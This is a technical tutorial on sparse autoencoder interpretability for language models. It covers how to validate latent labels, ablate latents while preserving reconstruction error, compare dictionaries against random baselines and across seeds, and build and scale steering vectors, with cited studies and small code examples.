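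The specialists mostly changed with the form. The leading specialist was latent 7029 for "2 + 2" and other sums in symbols, and latent 4163 for "two plus two" and the longer phrases. Across all topics at layer 11, the top five specialists for two forms of the same content had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.13. Two lists of five that share one latent have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, so two forms typically had about one specialist in common.

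The scoring didn't force this result, because the learner left the topic's other forms out of the comparison when ranking specialists for one form. Being active on those other forms therefore did not lower a latent's score. "Mathematics" is too broad a label for latent 7029, and something like "arithmetic in symbols" fits the evidence better.

The evidence doesn't show what latent 4163 represents either. "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" have two number words in common, so the latent may simply respond to number words. Testing it on "Eight guests arrived at three" would help show whether it does.

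The learner also compared the activity of all 24,576 latents. Texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, and texts on different topics averaged 0.14. The learner concluded that the strongest latents track form while the dictionary as a whole tracks meaning. That is plausible, but many of the matched texts also share words ("just got coffee feeling good" and "I just got coffee and I feel good"), which would raise the similarity even without any shared representation of meaning.

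### Three tests on new text

The simplest test is to check whether the latent activates on new texts that fit the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that was automatically labelled "third-person singular verbs" but failed to activate on sentences written to fit that label, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. If only some of the new texts fail, the label may still be roughly right, because a more specific latent may have absorbed those cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats a latent's reliability on texts that should activate it as a separate property.

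Hard negatives are a stronger test because they look like positives but don't fit the label. Han and colleagues tested a Gemma latent, labelled as responding to thread locks in computer code, on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The latent stayed inactive, which supported the narrower label. A Qwen3-4B latent was labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it was inactive on "won't" and "don't" and responded to "can't". In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They find that these sentences expose over-broad labels more effectively.

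If a latent seems to depend on a single word, you can also randomize the context. EleutherAI put an activating token among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent was still active. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of latents stayed active, so a label that mentions context would be wrong for them.

Paraphrases test the opposite mistake by keeping the meaning and changing the words. For the "stop" latent, the three kinds of text might look like this:

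| Test | Text | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen positive | "They won't stop calling." | If inactive, the label is wrong or incomplete |
| Hard negative | "The bus stop won't reopen." | If active, the two words matter more than their order |
| Paraphrase | "They refuse to quit calling." | If active, the latent isn't tied to the word "stop" |

One failed paraphrase is weak evidence against a feature's name, because Huang and colleagues found that rare latents in GPT-2 dictionaries often go inactive on a paraphrase. A better test is to write about ten paraphrases and check whether the ones that fail share any wording.

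Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough use of these tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, a common way of finding "reasoning features". Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into the ordinary text. This made 45–90% of the latents noticeably more active, depending on the model, layer and data.

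A language model tested 248 of the remaining latents by writing texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to activate it. None of the 248 passed. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was very strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even latents with good labels might fail it. The token insertions are more informative because they needed no such search and show that a large difference between two sets of texts can come from a few words.

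### Ablation without the reconstruction error

The tests so far are about when a latent is active. Testing whether it affects the output requires an intervention, usually ablation, but the obvious way to set a latent to zero also changes something else.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so an activation has three parts:

h = b + Dz + e

Here D is the decoder matrix, b its constant vector, z the latent values and e the reconstruction error. Suppose you change z to z′ and give the model b + Dz′ instead of h. The activation then changes by

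D(z′ − z) − e

The first term is the edit you wanted, and the second removes e, everything the autoencoder failed to capture. This happens even if you edit nothing (z′ = z). For the GPT-2 dictionary at layer 8, removing e alone raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.45.

The error can easily be larger than the edit. That dictionary explains 92.6% of the variance with about 65 active latents. If these contributed equally and at right angles to each other, the error would be more than twice as long as one latent's contribution.

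The remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call an error-preserving edit, is to put e back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ = z, this returns h exactly. To set latent i to zero, you only need to subtract z_i d_i, its value times its direction:

```python
def remove(h, hook):
    write = sae.encode(h)[..., i:i+1] * sae.W_dec[i]
    write[:, 0] = 0                  # leave the start marker alone
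    return h - write

edited = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[(hook, remove)])
```

The next step is to predict a specific effect and compare it with a control. The learner couldn't test whether the arithmetic latents help GPT-2 small to calculate, because the model can't do arithmetic. It continues "2+2" with "+2+2+2+2+2". But you can measure this repetition. If latent 7029 contributes to it, removing the latent should lower the probability of another plus sign more than removing a random direction of the same length would.

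Liu and Deng ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed latents whose promoted tokens formed a coherent list and measured the change in the logit of each list's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02–0.13 when they removed control latents of matched size. The gap is partly due to the design, because they measured each effect on the token that the latent's direction promotes most, but the result does confirm that later layers don't cancel the effect.

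A null result is harder to interpret. The model may have a second route to the same output, or several latents may share the feature, so that removing one changes little. Effects can also differ between texts, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues for repeating the same intervention in many contexts. If you test many latents, some will appear to matter by chance. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a statistical test that limits such false discoveries, using paired runs with and without a latent.

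Even a successful intervention can mislead, especially if it adds something instead of removing it. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose activation has three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Text A gives (2, 0, 1) and text B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Copying the part of A that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. The original difference in output came entirely from the third number, which the copy didn't change, even though the matching outputs seem to show that the copied direction explains it. The copy raised B's output by using A's first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change B's second number, which does affect it but was 0 for both texts.

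Few latents that pass tests on text also pass tests of their effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for translation latents in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Of the 22 that met a strict standard for discovery, only one had robust causal effects. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search for latents. Several agents found latents that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those latents could reliably steer the model.

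## How to tell whether a sparse autoencoder found anything real

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well, and its latents can have accurate labels, even if none of its directions matches a feature of the language model. Neither the training loss nor a test of the labels checks for such a match, because nobody has a list of the model's features.

Researchers have tried to get around this by building data whose features they know, by randomising parts of the autoencoder or the model to see whether the usual scores fall, and by training the same autoencoder twice.

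### Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the size and sparsity of each matched the data.

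TopK's 99.9% recovery rate, mentioned earlier, comes from a version of this test in which all features were equally common. The other three designs recovered almost none of the features but still explained about 67% of the variance. In a second version, feature frequencies were closer to those in real text, ranging from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

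The feature frequencies help explain the low recovery in the second version. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so an autoencoder loses little by leaving out the rest. The result from the first version is more damaging, because no feature there is rare, yet three designs still explained two-thirds of the variance with directions that matched almost none of the features.

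The test is harder than a real model in one way, because its features interfere with each other more. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features, each with strength 1, add noise of about 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, they would add about 0.16. But the test's features also occur independently of each other, which makes it easier. The synthetic results show that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but the 7–9% isn't an estimate for GPT-2. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models either, since TopK did no better than the other designs in the next test, which used real activations.

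### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of the weights at or near random values. If one of these autoencoders scores as well as a normally trained one, the score can't be evidence that the normal one learned anything in those weights.

The frozen-decoder baseline keeps its decoder directions random and trains only the encoder. If it scores as well as a fully trained autoencoder, a good score on that test doesn't show that the directions are meaningful. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder's rows random and trains only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely decides which texts activate a latent. If this baseline also matches the trained autoencoder, a good score doesn't require learned activation patterns.

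The soft-frozen decoder baseline trains each direction but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. Korznikov and colleagues added it after noticing that a normal autoencoder reached 80% explained variance in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started. By the end of training, it had reached only 86%. If the baseline scores as well as a fully trained autoencoder on a test, small adjustments to random directions are enough to pass that test.

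They used three tests besides reconstruction:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent and scored the label by detection on 100 texts.
- **Probing.** A classifier had to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most informative latent. Guessing would score 0.50.
- **Editing.** They replaced latent values on "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

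The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. On probing it was 0.69 against 0.72, and on editing 0.73 against 0.72. But these were not all the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
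| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches full training on every measure. With three runs of each dictionary, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

Some of the close scores have ordinary explanations. The interpretability test depends only on when a latent is active, so the decoder's directions don't affect the score. The texts where the latent was inactive were also chosen at random, which makes guessing easy. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. In the probing test, the classifier could pick the best of 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will match a concept by chance.

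The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it looks, because a latent can be useful without pointing straight at a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any random starting point is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in this model. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test, and it was clearly worse at editing, scoring 0.55 against 0.72.

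### Dictionaries for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

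On Pythia-6.9B, the label scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped at every layer tested, even though the randomised models had learned nothing. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that " Paris" had a different embedding each time it appeared. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the readable labels come from the token embeddings. In a randomised model, " Paris" still has the same embedding wherever it appears, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find. A latent can therefore be correctly labelled "the word Paris" even though it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned to compute.

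Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The label scores also separated trained from random models better at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, which is mildly encouraging for work on small models. A latent that is active on a single token is still weak evidence of learned structure, even if its label scores well.

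### Whether the same latents come back

If a dictionary reflects the model, training it again from a different random start should give much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner latent in the other run. The two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

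Many unshared latents had good labels. For example, a latent in one run responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87. The closest latent in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

The results for GPT-2 look better, partly because the matching rule was looser. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Labels for unstable latents were more likely to mention fragments of words, and removing these latents damaged the model's predictions much less.

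That last result is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents in their TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 rarely recurred. One possible reason is that a single direction dominates GPT-2's activations, and different runs could split it among several latents in different ways.

Chance doesn't explain the matches. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no pair of latents reached a cosine similarity of 0.7. Without the rotation, matched latents were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

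Training settings strongly affect how many latents recur across runs. On Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in both of the other runs with k = 64, but only 3% did with k = 256. Gerasimov and colleagues got 81% stable latents from ReLU with L1, compared with 52% from TopK at a similar L0, but ReLU with L1 had a lower explained variance (0.83 compared with 0.89). Longer training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

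The amount of distinct text matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents matched latents in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. So the 40–80 million activations that may be enough for good reconstruction on GPT-2 are probably too few for claims about individual latents.

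Testing for seed stability reveals failures that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while the labels could still score well. Frozen decoders would also fail the test, because two sets of random directions don't match. Even if two soft-frozen directions had moved towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

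An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the model, even if its exact direction is partly arbitrary. If a model represents the days of the week in a plane, for example, different runs may divide that plane along different lines. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 nearly always reappeared. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space.

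A latent that appears in every training run may still not be a feature. The L1 penalty encourages the autoencoder to merge features that occur together, whatever the initialization, so different runs can learn the same merged latent.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to real concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. The usual tool for detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Most probes are logistic regressions, which learn one direction and a threshold.

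In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For the autoencoder version, they chose up to 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those latents alone.

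Trying many methods and reporting the best one would favour whichever side had more attempts, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of training data, they chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with ordinary methods alone.

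They expected latents to help more when data was scarce or one class was rare, but found no average gain in either case. The autoencoder probe also didn't beat logistic regression when some training labels were deliberately wrong, and it tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because the latent responded to the English words.

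Weak baselines can make a sparse autoencoder look more useful than it is. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probe use every token in a text but restricted the ordinary probe to the last token, the autoencoder probe did better on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that could also use every token.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

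Small models show the same gap. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. This improved autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data for both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but probes on the raw activations still won. (Simpler directions are strong competitors in steering as well.)

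### What these results leave open

The usual defence of sparse autoencoders is that probes can only find what you already have labels for. Peng and colleagues made this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Lamsiyah and colleagues also accept that a reusable set of latents can help with exploration even when a probe is better at a fixed task.

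Kantamneni and colleagues' own work contains two examples. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but disagreed with many labels in a standard grammar dataset. The researchers checked those labels and found that they were often wrong. Another latent separated human from AI-written text by responding mainly to full stops, which exposed a flaw in that dataset, since the AI texts were more likely to end with one. The researchers later confirmed that an ordinary probe could have led to both discoveries. Still, they made them first by using the latents, and a dictionary provides many separate latents to investigate, while a probe provides only one direction.

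The defence justifies using sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. It doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's features, because an arbitrary latent can also suggest something true about a dataset. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen dictionaries had latents for future deadlines and for words expressing kindness. A fair test would check whether people discover more with a trained dictionary than with a frozen one, but none of these studies ran it.

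A second reply is that a trained dictionary may have found something real even if a frozen one matches it on a test, because the test may not measure how they differ. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries are also much more stable across seeds on trained models than on random ones, which is evidence that they pick up something the model learned.

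Doing worse than a probe is also weak evidence against the latents. A logistic regression can already learn any direction in the activation space, so even a perfect list of the model's features might improve on it only slightly, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four tests for one layer

You can do the main checks on one layer of GPT-2 small with three training runs of about three hours each. The first is a normal run, the second uses a frozen decoder, and the third repeats the first with a different random seed. Everything else, including the text and its order, should stay the same.

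**1. Train the random-decoder baseline.** With the SAELens configuration used earlier for layer 6, freezing the decoder takes one extra line:

```python
runner = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg)
runner.sae.W_dec.requires_grad_(False)   # keep the random directions
frozen = runner.run()
```

The frozen dictionary's `W_dec` should be identical before and after training, apart from any rescaling, and this is worth checking. Every score you report for the normal dictionary should then have the frozen dictionary's score next to it.

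**2. Compare the two seeds.** This code finds the best match in the second run for each latent in the first:

```python
import torch

def unit(sae):
    W = sae.W_dec.detach()
    return W / W.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)

A, B = unit(first), unit(second)
best = torch.cat([(a @ B.T).max(dim=1).values for a in A.split(1024)])
print((best >= 0.7).float().mean())
```

Dead latents can't be expected to match, so it's best to remove them before matching. For TopK or BatchTopK on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' figure of about 75% is a rough guide, though it will change with your width, k and amount of text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so comparing two of them can't replace this test.

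**3. Training a simple probe.** This test uses a property you can label, such as whether a review is positive, and a few hundred labelled examples. You train one logistic regression on the raw activations, one on a handful of the autoencoder's latents, and one on a handful of latents from the frozen dictionary, choosing the latents using only the training examples. You then test all three on held-out examples, including some from a different source.

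**4. Test labels on held-out text.** Draw 20 live latents at random from the normal dictionary and 20 from the frozen one, and shuffle them so you don't know which is which. Write each label from one set of texts and test it on another set that includes hard negatives. The random draw matters because almost any dictionary has a few impressive latents.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| The frozen dictionary scores as well as the normal one | That score is no evidence that the directions are meaningful. The dictionary may still be good. |
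| Few latents recur | Don't make claims about single latents yet. Try more text, a lower k or a small L1 penalty. |
| A latent has a good label but doesn't recur | The label describes a latent from this run, which may be an arbitrary slice of something real. |
| A latent recurs but its label fails | The direction is probably not an accident, but the name is wrong. |
| The raw probe beats the latents | Use the probe for detection. This says little about whether the latents are real. |
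| One latent nearly matches the raw probe, and no frozen latent does | The latent is a good candidate for a feature. |

None of the four tests shows that the model uses a latent. The next step in testing this is to ablate the latent while keeping the reconstruction error, using a random direction of the same length as a control.

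## How to build a steering vector and set its layer and strength

Unlike ablating a latent, which removes something the model produced, steering usually adds something it didn't produce. You therefore also have to choose how much to add, at which layer and at which tokens. A good direction can look useless if these settings are wrong.

### One pair of prompts

The simplest steering vector is the difference between two activations. Turner and colleagues introduced this method, called activation addition, in 2023, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

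1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property you want, such as "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces.
2. Run the model on both and store the residual stream at one layer.
3. Subtract position by position: v = h("Love") − h("Hate").
4. Run the model on a new prompt and add αv to the first few positions at the same layer.

With the vector added just before layer 6 of 48 at α = 5, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a compliment instead of an insult. The subtraction matters because it cancels what the two prompts share, such as being a single capitalised word at the start of a text. Adding "Love" alone produced text that was not very loving, even with α = 10.

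A steering vector built from a single pair of prompts also captures unintended differences between them, so its results are fragile. Subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" gave a vector that made GPT-2 XL's output angrier, but the same words in lower case with a leading space had little effect.

### The average over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. (Many papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues.) For N pairs, the steering vector is

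v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i)]

Their prompts were multiple-choice questions with an answer letter at the end. The two prompts in a pair differed only in that letter, and the researchers took both activations at its position. With this format, the desired answer should be A in about half the questions. If it were always A, the vector would mostly encode the difference between the letters.

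GPT-2 small isn't good at multiple-choice questions, but matched sentences work in the same way. This code builds a sentiment vector:

```python
site = "blocks.6.hook_resid_post"

def last(text):
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
    return cache[site][0, -1]

pairs = [("The film was wonderful", "The film was terrible"),
         ("I found the hotel lovely", "I found the hotel awful")]  # add more
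v = torch.stack([last(p) - last(n) for p, n in pairs]).mean(0)
d = v / v.norm()                     # unit length
```

A few dozen pairs are probably enough. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of pairs for Llama 3 models and found little improvement beyond 80 to 100. The biggest gain came between one pair and five. At strength 2, a vector from a single pair cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test by 31%, while vectors from five or more pairs didn't lower it.

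Matching the positive and negative prompts helps keep unrelated differences out of the steering vector. mlxterp's *Tutorial 4*, which shows how to run the method on an Apple laptop with Llama 3.2 1B, uses five positive and five negative prompts that don't match each other. It warns that the resulting vector may contain differences in topic and wording as well as sentiment.

Some targets, such as weddings or a city, have no obvious opposite. For these, you can subtract the average activation over neutral text instead. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) averaged activations over 500 generated texts about the target and subtracted the average over 500 texts the model generated from an empty prompt.

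### A latent's decoder direction

A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction without any contrasting prompts. Each latent i has a decoder direction d_i, so the steering vector is simply

v = d_i

In the code above, `sae.W_dec[i]` replaces `v`, and `site` must be the location whose activations the autoencoder was trained on. Choosing the latent is the hard part. Picking one because it is active on the right texts often fails, since what activates a latent can differ from what it promotes.

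*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples of steering Gemma 2 on the prompt "She saw a". A latent at layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Steering with it at medium strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promoted the word "hair". Steering with it at medium strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

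To find latents that affect the output, they amplify each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the tokens it promotes become. This measure, which they call the output score, needs only one run of the model per latent. Latents with high scores were concentrated in the last third of the layers, while latents in the first half mostly responded to input.

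Part of the evidence for this score is circular, because one test counted how often those same promoted tokens appeared in the steered text. A better test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

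It also helps to try several candidate latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. One reason to try others is feature splitting, where several latents may each carry part of the same concept.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared mean-difference vectors, decoder directions and two newer kinds of vector on nine targets, including London, weddings and praise. The score was the product of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for the target behaviour and one for coherence.

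| Vector, Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 | Average of nine targets | London |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Decoder direction of one latent | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Vector optimised for one latent | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Vector optimised for several latents | 0.47 | 0.52 |

To build the optimised vectors, you use a linear map that predicts how any steering vector will change the model's latents. You choose which latents should become active and solve for a vector with roughly that effect. This helps most when a direction has unwanted effects on other latents, but someone has to first fit a separate map for each layer.

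The low scores for decoder directions may be partly due to the layer. Layer 12 is in the first half of the model, where Arad and colleagues found few latents with a high output score. On Gemma 2 9B, the four methods' averages were closer together, ranging from 0.23 to 0.40.

### Adding, clamping and projecting out

Once you have a direction, there are several ways to use it. Adding applies the same push whatever the activation already contains:

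h′ = h + αv

Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value c, so the push depends on the latent's current value z_i:

h′ = h + (c − z_i)d_i

If a latent has a value of 2 on one token and 0 on the next, adding 5d_i pushes both tokens by 5, while clamping to 5 pushes the first by 3 and the second by 5. Clamping by adding these differences to the original activations keeps the reconstruction error. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also keeps the error when clamping. Arad and colleagues instead pass on the edited reconstruction without the error.

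Projecting out removes a direction. With d of unit length,

h′ = h − (d · h)d

If h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2, so projecting d out of h subtracts 2d and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. This method has no strength to set. A dot product of zero isn't always neutral, though. If ordinary text has a dot product of 3 with a sentiment direction, projecting that direction out moves the activation away from ordinary text and towards whichever sentiment has lower values. Projecting out a decoder direction also differs from setting its latent to zero, because the direction can have a nonzero dot product with the activation even when the latent is inactive.

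More recent methods change the operation itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares addition with Angular Steering, which rotates the activation within a plane, and with Linear-AcT, which moves it part of the way towards a transformed version of itself. Other work varies the strength by token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier that outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for each token. For an additive vector, their method reduces to

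h′ = h + g(h)αv

In one illustration, ordinary steering towards "pear" makes the model mention pears in every text, while gated steering does so only when the prompt is about fruit.

### The hook and the token positions

A hook is a function that the library calls when the model reaches a given point. The one below adds the direction in proportion to each activation's length, for reasons explained in the next part:

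```python
c = 0.5

def steer(h, hook):
    first = 1 if h.shape[1] > 1 else 0    # skip the start marker
    size = h[:, first:].norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    h[:, first:] += c * size * d
    return h

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(site, steer)]):
    print(model.generate("The restaurant was", max_new_tokens=30))
```

TransformerLens processes the whole prompt once and then one new token at a time, so this hook steers both the prompt and the continuation. The hook skips the start marker because the activation there is often extremely long, and a push proportional to its length would be huge.

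Published methods steer different positions. Activation addition steers only the first few tokens of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the whole prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues steer every position after the prompt. Returning `h` unchanged when `h.shape[1] > 1` approximates this last method, but it leaves the first new token unsteered, because the model predicts that token from the last position of the prompt.

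A vector added early in the text can affect later predictions only through attention. At the last position, it also changes the next prediction directly. In a small test on GPT-2 XL, adding a wedding vector at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning raised the average number of wedding words per text from 0.70 to 0.87, but often broke the grammar where the prompt met the continuation. The effects accumulate when every position is steered, so the text degrades at a lower strength. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, well-chosen positions may work better.

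### Why a raw strength means little

Suppose you use a raw strength of 1 in two models. In the first, the steering vector has length 10 and a typical activation has length 50, so you shift the activation by 20% of its length. In the second, the vector is more than twice as long, at 24, but a typical activation has length 200, so you shift it by only 12%.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this ratio across different sizes of Qwen3. It ranged from 12% to 27% and didn't change steadily with model size. They recommend a form that makes the displacement comparable:

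h′ = h + c|h|d

Here d has unit length, |h| is the length of the activation, and c is the steering strength. With c = 0.2, you add a vector of length 10 in the first model and 40 in the second, which is 20% of the activation's length in both cases.

The same conversion helps you interpret published strengths. For Gemma 2 models, Soo and colleagues found that performance began to fall at a strength of about 40 to 50 with unit-length vectors, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested clamping values from 100 to 575. These numbers come from different layers, model sizes and operations, so neither range is a sensible default for your model.

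A strength of c = 1 is already large. If d is at right angles to h, the cosine between the new activation and d is c/√(1 + c²):

| c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with d | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Since the next layer normalises its input, what it receives at c = 4 is almost entirely the steering vector.

Pushes of the same strength in relative units can still have different effects. GPT-2's outlier dimensions can account for much of an activation's length, so a push at c = 0.5 may be far larger relative to the other dimensions. The strength needed also varies between latents in the same layer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded the lowest strength that changed a chosen behaviour by 10 percentage points. This ranged from 2 to 10 for 88 of the latents, and the other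 12 didn't produce the change even at 20. Latents whose directions had close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength.

### From no effect to broken text

As strength rises, steering usually has no visible effect at first, then has the intended effect, then breaks the text. With the "hair" latent, a low strength changed nothing, a medium one produced the messy-haired girl, and a high one produced only "hair hair hair". In Hao and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, the intended answers became more common up to a strength of about 2 on Llama 3 8B and 6 on Llama 3 70B, then less common.

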